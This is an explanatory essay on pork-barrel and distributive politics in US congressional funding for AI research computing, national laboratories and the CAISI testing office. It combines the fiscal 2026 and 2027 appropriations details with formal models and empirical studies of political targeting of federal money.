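# Distributive politics in public AI infrastructure and safety research funding

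## What distributive politics is, and how AI money passes through Congress

Distributive politics is the politics of dividing public benefits among places or groups while all taxpayers share the cost. The classic benefits are roads, dams, military bases and research centres, which a government can hand out one at a time and put in a particular place. Much of the research concerns the United States Congress, whose members each answer to a single district or state. Congress now also funds AI computing for academic researchers, AI work at the government's own laboratories, and an office that tests advanced AI systems. How far distributive politics shapes this newer spending is an open question.

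In *Pork Barrel Politics*, a survey of the field, Evans describes distributive benefits as discrete, easily divided and aimed at particular populations, but paid for by everyone through taxes. Suppose Congress votes $43.5 million for a computing centre at one university. If taxes fell equally on the 435 House districts, each would pay $100,000. People near the university get a building, construction work and some permanent jobs. People in the other 434 districts get whatever benefit the centre's research brings them, and their share of the cost is too small to notice.

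The local member of Congress also benefits. Evans takes this point from David Mayhew, who argued in 1974 that legislators pursue particular local benefits because they can believably claim credit for them. A single member can rarely do that for a broad national policy.

Pork barrel spending is spending that legislators approve mainly because it benefits particular districts, whatever its value to the country. Evans mostly treats "pork barrel" and "distributive" as the same thing, while formal theorists keep "pork" for projects that cost more than they are worth. By the theorists' definition, the $43.5 million centre is pork if it yields $20 million of benefit but not if it yields $60 million. The ordinary definition depends on motive, so even a computing centre worth more than it costs may be pork if legislators vote for it mainly to benefit their districts. Evans thinks the distinction has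 little practical effect in Congress, because a district counts the money spent there as a benefit and voters do not see the cost. That seems right about members' incentives, but the distinction matters a great deal when judging whether the public got its money's worth.

An earmark is money that a named legislator directs to a named recipient in a spending bill. The House calls it community project funding and the Senate calls it congressionally directed spending. In *Oregon Fiscal Year 2027 Community-initiated Project Guidance*, Oregon senators Wyden and Merkley (2026) tell applicants that an earmark is a federal grant whose recipient, amount and purpose appear in the annual spending bills.

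### Earmarks, spread, siting and advocacy

Complaints about politics in research funding tend to run together four different things, and the imaginary computing centre can illustrate all of them.

Money is an earmark when the spending legislation names both the university and the sum, so no inference is needed. In the fiscal 2026 law, Congress designated $405,331,366 for 239 named projects handled by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to NIST's *Congressionally Identified Project Program (CIPP)* (2026). The recipients come from 44 states and the District of Columbia. In fiscal 2022, the total was only $37.6 million for 20 projects, according to a NIST briefing for recipients.

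The earmarks take up about a third of NIST's main research account, enough to distort comparisons between years' budgets. Congress enacted $1,249.2 million for the account in fiscal 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026), the president requested $729.2 million for fiscal 2027, which is 42 percent less. But presidents do not normally request money for legislators' earmarks, and if the earmarks are excluded from the fiscal 2026 figure, the cut is about 14 percent.

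Congress could instead fund ten centres and require one in each of ten regions. The law would not name any university, and expert reviewers could still pick the best applicant within each region. The rule would narrow each competition, though, and give legislators from all ten regions a reason to vote for the programme. It may also serve a public purpose, such as training people outside the usual few universities, so geographic spread alone is not evidence of pork-barrel spending.

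Political siting is harder to see. An agency head or the White House passes over a better site for one that helps an ally, and the documents may not show it. Proving that this happened requires knowing which site would have won otherwise. Reviewers' scores, a cost comparison, or a pattern across many decisions might reveal it.

A senator who writes in support of a home-state university's application is engaging in ordinary advocacy, and the letter changes nothing if the reviewers had already ranked that application first. Members of Congress also have a strong incentive to claim credit for a grant whether or not they had any part in it, so a press release is weak evidence of influence.

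### The AI programmes and their subcommittees

Each chamber's appropriations committee has twelve subcommittees, one for each annual spending bill. Two of those bills matter most for public AI funding.

The bill for Commerce, Justice, Science and related agencies, or CJS, pays for the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of university research outside medicine. NSF leads the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, or NAIRR, which gives researchers access to computing, data and AI models. The CJS bill also pays for NIST, which houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. CAISI, the US counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, tests advanced AI systems and develops methods for testing them.

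The Energy and Water Development bill funds AI work at the Department of Energy's national laboratories, which operate some of the largest publicly owned supercomputers. It also funds the Army Corps of Engineers' dams and harbours, one of the most traditional subjects of pork barrel politics. When the fiscal 2026 bills became law, Hal Rogers of Kentucky chaired the House CJS subcommittee and Chuck Fleischmann of Tennessee chaired the energy and water subcommittee (House Appropriations Committee, *Advancing American Strength*, 2026).

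This division of labour determines what AI programmes compete with for money. NAIRR and CAISI draw on the same allocation as NASA, the FBI, federal prisons and the weather service, so CAISI is more likely to compete with a prison or a satellite than with a supercomputer at an energy laboratory. For fiscal 2027, the draft Senate bill would provide $81.06 billion in regular discretionary money for everything in that allocation, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

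### The route of one dollar

Federal money for AI research through NSF starts in the president's budget request. For fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026, the administration requested about $3.96 billion for NSF, down from the $8.75 billion enacted for fiscal 2026, and planned to concentrate the smaller sum on AI and quantum research, among other things. These figures come from *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, by the Stand Up for Science Foundation, an advocacy group that opposes the cuts. A president can therefore try to move money from one agency to another, or from social science to AI, before Congress acts. Agency heads also bargain with the White House over the request. But the request does not bind Congress. The House Appropriations Committee settled on $7 billion for NSF in fiscal 2027, and the Senate committee's draft has about $8.83 billion.

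In the textbook sequence, authorization comes next, though in practice it may come late or never. An authorization permits a programme and may suggest a sum, but it provides no money. CAISI was already operating in June 2026 when the House Science Committee advanced Representative Jay Obernolte's bill to put the centre into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Legislators who want to steer money can write rules into an authorization about who may apply, how many centres there must be or which regions must have one, and these rules can outlast any single year's budget.

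Appropriations bills provide the money, and subcommittees write the first drafts. Members submit their earmark requests at this stage. Each House member could submit 15 for fiscal 2026, according to a guide from the Office of Rep. Adam Smith, and 20 for fiscal 2027, according to one from the Office of Rep. Friedman (2026). For-profit firms cannot receive earmarks. For NIST projects, the House now allows colleges and universities as the only eligible non-profits, so an independent AI safety charity cannot receive one. A company can still lobby for a programme whose funding it is well placed to win.

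Most theories of Congress predict that members of the responsible committee will get more than their share. One reason, according to Evans, is that a chair who wants a bill to pass wants the whole committee to support it on the floor, and local projects help secure that support. On this account, the chair may care about the national policy and use the projects to get it passed.

The text of an appropriations bill is often broad, with one sum for a whole account. Much of the detail is in an explanatory statement. Each chamber's committee prepares its own version, and House and Senate negotiators usually settle on a joint one for the final law. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*, for a different fiscal 2027 bill, sets out the working rule that any item with a dollar amount in the law or its accompanying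 reports counts as a separate "program, project, and activity". The committee expects an agency to explain in detail any proposal to move money between items. A legislator can therefore secure a sum for one laboratory or programme without the bill mentioning it. The statement is not by itself law, but an agency that ignores it has to seek funding from the same committee the next year.

Leaders then tend to combine bills. The law President Trump signed on January 23, 2026 contained the fiscal 2026 appropriations for NSF, NIST and the energy laboratories, as well as the Interior Department. Members and the president had to accept or reject the whole package, even if they objected to only one project in it.

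After the president signs a spending bill, the agency sends the committees a spending plan (within 45 days under the health and education bill), and its head has real discretion wherever Congress left a budget line broad. The White House can also slow the money down. The Stand Up for Science Foundation describes growing concern in Congress about agencies that delay research money, redirect it or fail to spend it, and the Senate drafts for fiscal 2027 contain new reporting and notification requirements in response. This suggests that money appropriated for AI research may arrive late or not at all.

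The last step is the award. In a competitive programme, the agency publishes a call for proposals, and experts, usually outside scientists, judge the quality of the proposals in a merit review. But agency officials write the call and make the final choice. Evans cites a 1979 study by Arnold, who argued that agencies distribute benefits strategically to maintain their support in Congress. If Arnold is right, an agency head may favour a powerful member's district without being asked, in which case a search for incriminating letters would find nothing.

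Earmark recipients don't compete for their money, but they must still apply for it. NIST opens a 30-day window in which only the designated recipients may apply, and it allows some flexibility over scope and budget as long as the outcome is consistent with the law. For construction projects in the fiscal 2026 law, NIST published its call for applications, *2026 Congressionally Identified Construction Grant Program* (2026), on April 10, eleven weeks after the signing and more than halfway through the fiscal year.

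Contractors have the most influence over where money is spent once they hold an award. A firm that wins a large contract chooses its subcontractors and often decides where the work will happen. If it expects to need votes in Congress for next year's money, it has a reason to spread that work over many districts. The energy laboratories are unusual because contractors, many of them universities or university partnerships, run nearly all of them for the government.

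### The fiscal 2027 bills in December 2026

As of December 7, 2026, neither of the two bills that provide most of this AI money had become law for fiscal 2027. Agencies were operating under a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that funds them, usually at the previous year's rate, until a full spending bill passes. The House passed the resolution on September 1, according to ABC News' *House passes funding bill, avoiding shutdown ahead of midterm elections* (2026), and it expires on December 11.

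The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its CJS and energy and water bills on November 12 and the last of its twelve bills four days later. The CJS bill, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), is marked as a draft "in preparation for markup", the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. The committee had therefore not yet voted on the Senate's proposed $8.83 billion for NSF when it released the text.

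By the end of November, few people in Congress expected to finish the full-year bills in time. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) quotes Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Senate committee, who had heard colleagues discuss only another stopgap, perhaps "with some anomalies". Anomalies are exceptions that fund particular programmes above or below the standard rate, so even a stopgap can change where money goes. The White House had already sent Congress a list of requests that included missile defence and firefighting.

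Senate leaders then wanted a stopgap lasting into early 2027 as part of a large package with defence policy and a farm bill, while House Republican leaders were pushing a separate stopgap to March 19, according to Rosenberg (2026), in *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown*. They had no deal on December 7, and the Senate had dropped a procedural vote planned for that evening. The disputes were over the Iran war, munitions and food aid rather than science.

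At the usual rate, either plan would keep NSF at roughly its fiscal 2026 level for some months, more than twice the president's fiscal 2027 request. Either would also delay the decision until after January 3, when the new Congress begins and unfinished bills from the old one lapse. Democrats won the House in November, and *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) describes Hakeem Jeffries as its presumptive speaker. A House with new subcommittee chairs would then take up the full-year figures for NAIRR, the energy laboratories and CAISI.

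## Why legislators vote for projects that cost more than they are worth

A House member can claim credit for winning a computing centre for the district, and so has a reason to ask for one. But if every House member votes, a bill needs 218 votes, and for a single centre 217 of them would have to come from members whose districts pay and get no building. Political scientists and economists have several models of how such bills pass anyway. The models differ on whether nearly every district gets something or only a bare majority does. They also differ on whether the waste comes from projects that are too big or from projects that nobody should have built.

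### The common-pool problem

The classic model is from Weingast, Shepsle and Johnsen's *The Political Economy of Benefits and Costs* (1981). Each of n districts gets one project, and the district's legislator chooses its size, x. The project brings the district a benefit b(x) and costs c(x). Bigger projects bring more benefit, but each extra unit of size adds less than the one before.

For the country as a whole, a project should grow until one more unit adds exactly as much benefit as cost:

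b′(x) = c′(x)

Here b′ is the benefit of one more unit and c′ is its cost. But taxpayers everywhere share the bill, so the district pays only 1/n of it, and its legislator wants the project to grow until

b′(x) = c′(x)/n

Since the extra benefit shrinks as the project grows, the second condition holds at a larger size than the first. This is the common-pool problem, in which each district gets all the benefit of its own project but pays only a fraction of the cost.

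Suppose ten districts each want a computing centre, and equipment costs $5 million per unit. In millions of dollars, a centre with x units costs c(x) = 5x and provides a benefit of b(x) = 10x − x²/2. Net benefit is greatest at five units, where the marginal benefit, 10 − x, equals the unit cost of 5. At that size each centre is worth $37.5 million and costs $25 million, a net gain of $12.5 million per district.

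But the legislator's district pays only $0.5 million towards each extra unit, so the legislator sets 10 − x equal to 0.5 and asks for 9.5 units. If all ten legislators get what they ask for, each district has a centre worth $49.875 million and a tax bill of $47.5 million, and its net gain falls to $2.375 million. The ten centres cost $475 million instead of $250 million, and the extra $225 million buys only about $124 million of benefit.

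A legislator who cuts a request alone leaves their own district worse off. Cutting one request back to 5 units would cost that district $12.375 million in benefits and save it only $2.25 million in tax, because the other nine districts would collect the rest of the saving. If each legislator counted even a tenth of the money spent in their district as a benefit in itself, they would all ask for 10 units, and the net gain would disappear.

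The waste grows with the number of districts, a result known as the law of 1/n. With the same curves and 435 districts, each legislator would ask for almost 10 units and the net gain per district would be about $57,000. Crowley (2019) notes in *The Law of 1/n Revisited* that statistical tests of the law have had mixed results. One reason may be that the model has a single chamber. In *The Law of k/n*, Chen and Malhotra (2007) add a second chamber, with several lower-chamber districts inside each upper-chamber district. If legislators can aim projects only at the larger area, a lower-chamber member shares each project with neighbouring districts and has less reason to push for a big one. In their model, spending rises with the size of the upper chamber but falls as the ratio of lower-chamber to upper-chamber seats increases.

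Chen and Malhotra also cite work by Primo and Snyder showing that the law can fail when a project's benefits spill over into other districts. The research benefits of a computing project spread widely because researchers can use a distant machine over a network, though the construction work and the permanent jobs do not.

The evidence for the basic incentive is stronger than the evidence for the law of 1/n. In 1986 Congress made local taxpayers pay a larger share of federal water projects. DelRossi and Inman (1999) found in *Changing the Price of Pork* that legislators then chose smaller projects, and that the new rule cut total proposed spending in their sample by 35 percent.

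### Bare majorities and near-unanimous votes

In the ten-centre example, every district still comes out slightly ahead. If each unit cost $6 million instead, legislators would ask for 9.4 units, and each district would pay $56.4 million for a centre worth $49.8 million. *Parochial Interests and the Centralized Provision of Local Public Goods* (Knight 2003) restates the model with a final vote in which each legislator compares the whole package with no spending at all. This package would fail that vote because every district would lose. A package that covers every district can therefore be too large, but legislators have no reason to approve one that leaves every district worse off.

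They do have a reason if a majority can leave the others out. Let there be N districts, and let M be the smallest number that makes a majority. Each project now has a fixed size, with benefit b and cost c. If only the M members of the majority get projects, the total cost is Mc and every district pays (M/N)c. A member of the majority gains whenever

b > (M/N)c

With ten districts, M is 6, so a project needs to return only a little over 60 cents on the dollar. If each project costs $10 million and is worth $7 million to its district, six of them cost $60 million, or $6 million per district. The six districts in the majority gain $1 million each, the other four lose $6 million each, and the country is $18 million worse off. In the House, where a majority is 218 of 435, the threshold is about 50 cents on the dollar. Chari and Cole (1995) give the same intuition in *A Contribution to the Theory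 of Pork Barrel Spending*. A bill's proponent needs the votes of only half the legislature, and so considers the costs to only half of it. They also find that arrangements that would leave everyone better off are hard to sustain.

Yet Congress often passes such bills by much more than a bare majority. Weingast (1979) offers an explanation in *A Rational Choice Perspective on Congressional Norms*. Before a majority forms, members don't know whether they will be in it. If every majority of M out of N members is equally likely, each member has an M/N chance of getting a project that is worth b to their district and costs c. Each pays (M/N)c in tax whether or not they get one, so the expected gain is (M/N)(b − c). If everyone gets a project, each member gains b − c for certain. This is larger when b exceeds c, so members prefer universalism, the practice of giving nearly every district a share.

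Weingast's argument explains near-unanimous votes for worthwhile projects but not for wasteful ones, because it requires that b exceed c. If each project is worth $12 million and costs $10 million, universalism gives each of the ten legislators $2 million instead of an expected $1.2 million. If each project is worth only $7 million, universalism gives each legislator a sure loss of $3 million instead of an expected loss of $1.8 million, and before the majority formed, all ten would have preferred to ban the projects. The argument also weakens when members can guess who will be in the majority, as they can if one party controls the chamber and votes together.

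Baron and Ferejohn (1989), in *Bargaining in Legislatures*, drop the assumption that members can hold each other to a norm. Their legislature divides a fixed sum, which is closer to what an appropriations subcommittee does with its allocation. A member chosen at random proposes a division. If a majority votes for it, the game ends. If not, a proposer is again chosen at random.

Suppose eleven members are dividing a dollar that keeps its full value if they delay. A member who votes no can expect an eleventh of the dollar from the next round, so an offer of about 9 cents is enough to win a yes vote. The proposer offers that much to five others, keeps about 55 cents and gives the remaining five nothing. If delay reduces the dollar's value, the proposer can offer less and keep more.

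This version assumes a closed rule, under which members can only accept or reject the proposal. Under an open rule another member may amend it, and that member may be someone the proposer left out. Sharing with more members lowers that risk, so coalitions can be larger and the division more equal. *Majoritarian Incentives, Pork Barrel Programs, and Procedural Control* (Baron 1991) applies the same bargaining model to programmes whose taxes exceed their benefits. Some of these programmes pass with bare majorities under a closed rule. Fewer pass under an open rule, and a wasteful programme never gets universal support. When leaders bring a combined spending package to a final vote, the procedure is closer to a closed rule.

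### Pork as the price of a national policy

The models so far concern bills that contain only local projects, but such bills are rare. Evans (2004) argues in *Greasing the Wheels* that the more important use of local projects is to buy votes for "general interest" bills, which affect the whole country. This is the main argument that pork can be worth its cost.

The book opens with the tax reform of 1985 and 1986, which lowered personal tax rates and closed many loopholes. Dan Rostenkowski, who chaired the House tax-writing committee, spent the morning before the committee's vote phoning members about special tax breaks in the bill for their areas, including breaks for stadiums in Cleveland and Miami and parking garages in Memphis. Members who planned to vote no got nothing. President Clinton later won House votes for the North American Free Trade Agreement in a similar way, by offering favours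 that included help for farmers in particular districts.

Even a good bill can need projects to pass. Members get little credit for a national policy, so they can take a popular position on it and leave the work to others. A project gives a member a personal stake in whether the bill passes. The leader, who may be a committee chair, a party leader or the president, already has the support of members who favor the bill on its merits, and needs to offer projects only to win the remaining votes.

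Suppose a national research bill would bring a net benefit of $100 million but is three votes short. Three members will each vote yes in return for a project that costs $10 million and is worth $7 million. The three projects lose $9 million in total, so the country still gains $91 million. The bill would become a net loss only if passing it took 34 or more such projects.

Leaders who win votes by handing out projects will probably have to give projects to more members the next time. In the 1987 highway bill, committee leaders gave projects to 76 House members, about 17 percent of the chamber, according to Evans's later review. The figure was 60 percent in the next highway bill and 86 percent of districts by 1998. Evans attributes the increase to members learning to hide their support for the underlying bill until leaders gave them a project in return.

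The argument also depends on the national bill being worthwhile. Evans uses "general interest" to mean only that a bill affects the whole country or a large part of it, so its costs may still exceed its benefits. Earmarks themselves cost relatively little, peaking at 1.1 percent of federal spending in fiscal 2005. But that figure excludes any waste in larger programmes that Congress expanded or redesigned to win votes, which is the more relevant risk for a national computing programme.

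Leaders may also want projects of their own. *Bargaining in Legislatures over Particularistic and Collective Goods* (Volden and Wiseman 2007) models a proposer who divides one budget between local projects and a collective good that benefits every member. Suppose there are five members, they cannot amend the proposal, and delay reduces the money's value by a fifth. A dollar of collective spending is worth 1 to every member, and a dollar of local spending is worth 1.5 to the one district that gets it. Under the paper's formula, the proposer puts 55 cents of each dollar into the collective good, keeps 45 cents for the home district, and wins all five votes.

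If the value of local spending rises from 1.5 to 2, the collective share rises to 62 cents. The other members now have more to gain from voting no and hoping to become the proposer, so they need a better offer. But when the local value is slightly above 2, the collective good gets nothing, because the proposer does better by buying two votes with local money. The five members together would be best off with purely collective spending until the local value reached 5.

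Conversely, when members want the national programme more, its proposer can divert more of its funding to the home district and still win their votes, which is unwelcome for reformers.

### Voters, committees and parties

All these models assume that legislators gain votes by bringing money home. The evidence that voters reward this is weaker than members' behaviour suggests. Evans cites a national survey in which respondents ranked bringing money or projects to the district last among a representative's duties. Most said they would prefer their own member to forgo projects to reduce the deficit, even if other members kept taking them. People may tell a pollster this and still reward a member who brings projects home. Results for individual members are mixed. Voters in a poor Pennsylvania coal district re-elected Daniel Flood after his indictment for bribery, but Jack Brooks of Texas lost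 his seat in 1994 after 42 years of bringing large amounts of federal money to his district.

The models require only that legislators believe projects will help them win re-election. *Distributive Politics and Electoral Incentives*, which covers seven US states, found that legislators brought less state money to their districts when term limits barred them from running again, which is hard to explain if they expected no electoral benefit. The benefit may also be indirect. Evans notes that when a project mainly benefits a few firms, the legislator may gain more in campaign contributions than in votes. This seems likely for a computing centre because it has large equipment contracts and a small permanent staff.

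Many models also assume that committees control who gets what, and that members join the committees whose money their districts want most. Support for the second assumption depends on how researchers measure what members want. Members of the House Appropriations Committee have overall voting records much like those of the rest of their parties. But Evans reports a study of district characteristics in which, on most of the subcommittees examined, the typical member's district needed the subcommittee's money more than the average district did. Statistical studies mostly find that committee members get extra money for their districts, though not in every programme.

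This kind of self-selection is more common on committees with narrow jurisdictions. Few members would join a subcommittee as broad as CJS to get AI money. When an agency awards funds by competition, eligibility rules and outside reviewers also limit the subcommittee's influence over who gets them, so a model in which the proposer hands out the money fits earmarks far better than it fits NSF grants.

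A strong party changes how much of a project's cost legislators take into account. In the example of ten computing centres at $5 million a unit, suppose that a party with six of the ten seats decides their sizes jointly and funds only its own districts. It counts six-tenths of the cost of each unit, or $3 million, so it sets 10 − x equal to 3 and builds centres of 7 units.

| Who sets the size | Centres | Units in each | Total cost ($ million) | Total net gain ($ million) |
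|---|---|---|---|---|
| A planner who counts every cost | 10 | 5 | 250 | 125 |
| Each legislator alone | 10 | 9.5 | 475 | 23.75 |
| A disciplined party with six seats | 6 | 7 | 210 | 63 |

The party wastes less money than ten legislators acting alone do, but partly by making four districts pay $21 million each and get nothing in return. These figures also complicate Weingast's case for universalism, which is attractive only if something keeps the projects from growing. A legislator with a six-in-ten chance of being in the party would expect $6.3 million, well above the $2.375 million that each gets when all legislators set the size of their own projects.

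Knight describes Robert Inman's attempt to measure the effect of parties. Inman treated 1972 as the point when control of decisions in Congress moved from strong parties to individual members, and attributed a significant part of the later growth in federal grants to this change. A single date is weak evidence, since much else changed in the 1970s. Parties have also become far more cohesive since then, and Evans finds some signs that the distribution of projects has become more partisan as they have. Party leaders have another reason to limit pork, because voters may blame the whole party for waste, but they also have a reason to hand it out, because projects may save the party's most endangered seats.

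### Many sites, one site or hardly any local jobs

The models make different predictions for different kinds of AI programme.

A programme with many possible sites, such as a set of regional computing centres, should pass most easily. If the budget can grow, the common-pool model predicts centres larger than the work requires. If the budget is fixed, each added site makes the others smaller, which may be worse for machines whose value depends on their size. If the highway bills are a guide, the number of sites will rise each time Congress renews the programme. But as Evans points out, universalism is impossible where few districts are eligible. In the 1990s, Army Corps water projects reached more than 90 percent of House districts, while most other kinds of earmark went to a minority. Computing centres need a capable host and a lot of electricity, so they should spread less widely than water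 projects unless Congress loosens the requirements.

Local benefits alone can win a majority for a single-site programme only before legislators know where it will go. Suppose a machine costs $10 million, shared equally by ten districts, and is worth $7 million to the district that gets it. If six districts have an equal chance, each expects about $1.17 million of benefit for $1 million of tax, and all six vote yes. Once the site is chosen, five of the six are paying $1 million for a machine they did not get. So support should be broad during the competition and fall when it ends. To survive after that, a programme needs national value, a place in a larger package, or subcontracts in other districts. Where politics decides the site, the bargaining models suggest it is most likely to be in the home district of someone who wrote the bill.

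A small office that tests AI systems creates almost no local jobs, so none of the mechanisms above gives a member a local reason to fight for it. Its budget is also too small to offer much to anyone who wants the money for something else. Its funding should therefore depend on how much legislators and the president value the national benefit. In Volden and Wiseman's model, such spending survives while members value it highly relative to local projects, but can drop abruptly to nothing when they don't. Supporters could respond by winning votes with projects elsewhere in the bill, as Rostenkowski did, or by spreading the safety work over more districts. A low budget would not prove the theory right, because legislators who doubted the office's usefulness would also give it very little money.

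## Who gets federal money, according to the statistical evidence

In Baron and Ferejohn's bargaining model, whoever makes the proposal keeps the largest share. Researchers testing this on Congress have usually looked for extra money in the districts of committee chairs and party leaders, and their results differ from one programme to the next. Berry, Burden and Howell (2009), in *The President and the Distribution of Federal Spending*, argued that the proposer is the president, who drafts the budget before Congress sees it and whose appointees run the agencies that choose many of the recipients. Political scientists use the term presidential particularism for a president's steering of money towards politically useful places or groups.

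### Spending in general

Berry and colleagues traced nearly all federal spending outside defence to the 435 House districts for each year from 1984 to 2004. About three quarters of it went through broad programmes such as Social Security, where a formula sets the payments. They excluded those and studied the hundreds of smaller programmes whose spending varies widely between districts, which together gave the average district $549 million a year. They then tested whether each district received more in years when its representative belonged to the president's party than in other years. Comparing a district with itself removes the effect of its permanent features, such as a port or a large university.

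Districts did receive more in those years, by 4 to 5 percent, or about $27 million. Districts whose members had won their last election by less than five points also received about 8 percent more, and those with first-term members about 3 percent less. But committee chairs, members of the Appropriations Committee and the majority party as a whole had no reliable advantage, which counts against the idea that committees control who gets federal money.

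The 5 percent could reflect ordinary party policy rather than favouritism. Districts moved into or out of the president's party 979 times in the data, and 760 of those moves came with a new president. The White House changed party only twice in the period, in 1993 and 2001, and a new president also brings new policies. If a Democratic president expands grants for city buses, for example, Democratic districts gain because cities mostly elect Democrats, even if the White House didn't consider how districts vote. The result held when Berry and colleagues dropped each president from the data in turn, so no single president explains it, but that test can't separate favouritism from party policy.

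Kriner and Reeves (2015), in *Presidential Particularism and Divide-the-Dollar Politics*, studied counties from 1984 to 2008 and found that swing states did especially well in years when a president was seeking re-election. This timing is some evidence of electoral motives, since policy preferences alone would not obviously produce it.

In *Presidential Particularism*, Stratmann and Wojnilower (2015) used monthly data on agencies' project grants from 2009 and 2010 to test whether awards were timed around the election and House votes. Districts with Democratic representatives and strongly Democratic states received a larger share, mainly from the departments of Health, Education and Agriculture, while Transportation showed little favouritism. Yet the Democratic districts' advantage did not grow before the 2010 election, and neither loyal Democrats nor moderates of either party gained before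 the House votes on health care and financial regulation. They conclude that the president was trying to influence elections but not legislators. Policy differences could explain a steady advantage just as well, and there is little to compare it with because the data cover only one president and two years, with Democrats in control of both chambers.

Agencies may have their own reasons to please Congress, as Arnold argued. The 2006 election allows a test of this, because Democrats took control of Congress while George W. Bush remained president. In *Contracts, Agency Vulnerability, and the Allocation of Federal Funds*, Lin and Kasdin (2019) used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. They found that agencies gave larger contracts to Democratic districts after the election. This shift was larger at agencies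 whose programmes had scored badly in the Bush administration's own ratings, and which presumably had most to fear from new overseers. The design assumes that contracts in both groups of districts would have moved in parallel without the election, and one election is a small sample. Lin and Kasdin measured the size of contracts because they reasoned that legislators can only claim credit for contracts that people notice. Their result can therefore be true even if the majority party's districts get no more money in total.

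### Cases where politics mattered less

*The Political Economy of Discretionary Spending* (Boone, Dube and Kaplan, 2014) found little political targeting in the 2009 stimulus law, where it should have been easy to find. The law put $308 billion into contracts, grants and loans, and critics called it a "porkfest". Places represented by party leaders, committee leaders or the senators whose votes decided the bill received no more than others, and neither did marginal districts. Democratic districts received $95 more per resident than Republican ones, but adjusting for characteristics used in the funding formulas, such as poverty, reduced the gap to $34, which could have been due to chance.

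Boone and colleagues acknowledge that adjusting for poverty would hide some of the political influence if Democrats wrote poverty into the formulas partly because poor districts elect Democrats. The law was also unusual because it contained no earmarks and Congress passed it in an emergency, for a new president who had campaigned against earmarks. Even so, its spending came under the same administration and in much the same period as the grants Stratmann and Wojnilower studied, so ordinary differences between districts probably explain part of their pattern too.

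Legislators did influence what the stimulus paid for. Boone and colleagues mention that Arlen Specter, a Republican senator whose vote the bill needed, used that position to get more money for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. A study of where the money went cannot detect this kind of influence.

Spending during the Second World War suggests that politics has less influence on where money goes when few places can do the work. Rhode, Snyder and Strumpf (2017), in *The Arsenal of Democracy*, examined the $196 billion that the government spent on military supply contracts during the war. States' existing manufacturing capacity explains more than 60 percent of the variation in spending between them. A state's chance of deciding the 1944 presidential election explains almost nothing, and seats on the military and appropriations committees made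 no significant difference. By contrast, most studies of the New Deal, when Roosevelt was also president, do find some political targeting. Fleck and Kilby (2001), in *Foreign Aid and Domestic Politics*, found little sign that the government placed foreign aid contracts to win votes in the House, apparently because members' votes on aid did not respond to the contracts.

### Research grants behind peer review

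At NIH, outside scientists score each proposal and an institute director makes the final choice, so a legislator cannot directly award a grant to a home university. Hegde (2008), in *Political influence behind the veil of peer review*, argues that legislators get around this by favouring fields in which home-state researchers are likely to win grants. They can do this because Congress divides the NIH budget among the agency's institutes, and its committees use their reports to urge more research on particular diseases, treatments or questions.

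One House report, for instance, urged research on the health effects of moderate wine drinking, and in 1996 the University of California at San Francisco received a grant to study them. Nancy Pelosi, who represented San Francisco, had joined the subcommittee. Hegde admits that such cases prove little, since the university might have won the grant anyway.

Hegde studied NIH grants to 8,310 institutions from 1984 to 2003, comparing what each institution received when its state had more members on the House subcommittee for NIH with what it received when the state had fewer. Each additional member was associated with a 5.9 percent increase in grants. The increase was 8.8 percent for public universities and 10.3 percent for small businesses. Additional Senate subcommittee members were not associated with a significant increase. Hegde attributes about $1.7 billion, or 4.6 percent, of the $37 billion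 that NIH awarded in 2002 and 2003 to committee influence.

Institutions made these gains in fields where they were relatively weak. Peer review alone concentrates money on strong groups, so the committee's influence spread it more widely. Whether that was harmful depends on whether the weaker groups had good projects that reviewers overlooked, which we cannot determine from grant totals.

Hegde's best evidence comes from cases in which members left. Grants to an institution rose by about 6 percent while its state had a seat and returned to their earlier level after the state lost it. Six of the nine departures in this test were due to death or retirement from public life, so a change in local research is unlikely to have caused them.

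Still, the estimate depends on members from only about 20 states. When Hegde separated states with one member from those with two, nearly all the gain appeared in the latter, though the figures were imprecise. The effect within a member's own district was 2.7 percent and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Hegde points out that few recipients are in those districts, but a legislator who wants credit from local voters should care most about the district.

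### What lobbying buys, and what earmarked money produces

Academic earmarks avoid peer review. The practice dates from the late 1970s, when Tufts University hired two lobbyists to help fund a nutrition centre. Annual earmarks to universities grew from less than $17 million in 1980 to nearly $1.7 billion in 2001. In fiscal 2026 Congress gave colleges and universities about $2 billion of its $16 billion in earmarks (Aguilar-Smith and McCambly, 2026, *Democrats and Republicans approve university earmarks just not the same way*). Some of that money is unrelated to research.

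Lobbying for earmarks seems to work mainly for universities represented on the congressional appropriations committees. De Figueiredo and Silverman (2006), in *Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying*, found that 10 percent more lobbying brought 2.8 percent more earmarked money to universities with a representative on the House Appropriations Committee, and 3.5 percent more to those with a senator on the Senate committee. Other universities gained little or nothing from lobbying. If a university spends $100,000 on lobbying and receives $2 million in earmarks, another $10,000 of lobbying would bring it an additional $56,000 with a House member on the committee, or $70,000 with a senator.

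Universities that expect to win may lobby harder, which would make lobbying look more effective than it is. De Figueiredo and Silverman therefore used instrumental variables, a method that relies only on differences in lobbying caused by an outside factor. In their 2002 draft, they also report that top research universities were less likely to receive earmarks, probably because these universities do well in ordinary competitions.

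Supporters of earmarks argue that a new laboratory helps a less established university compete for grants later. Payne, in *Do Congressional Earmarks Increase Research Output at Universities?*, tested a related claim using data on publications from more than 200 universities between 1981 and 1998. Earmarks raised the number of articles by 8 to 14 percent a year on average and lowered citations per article by 9 to 57 percent. The earmarks seem to have funded more research but of lower quality, as judged by citations, the usual measure.

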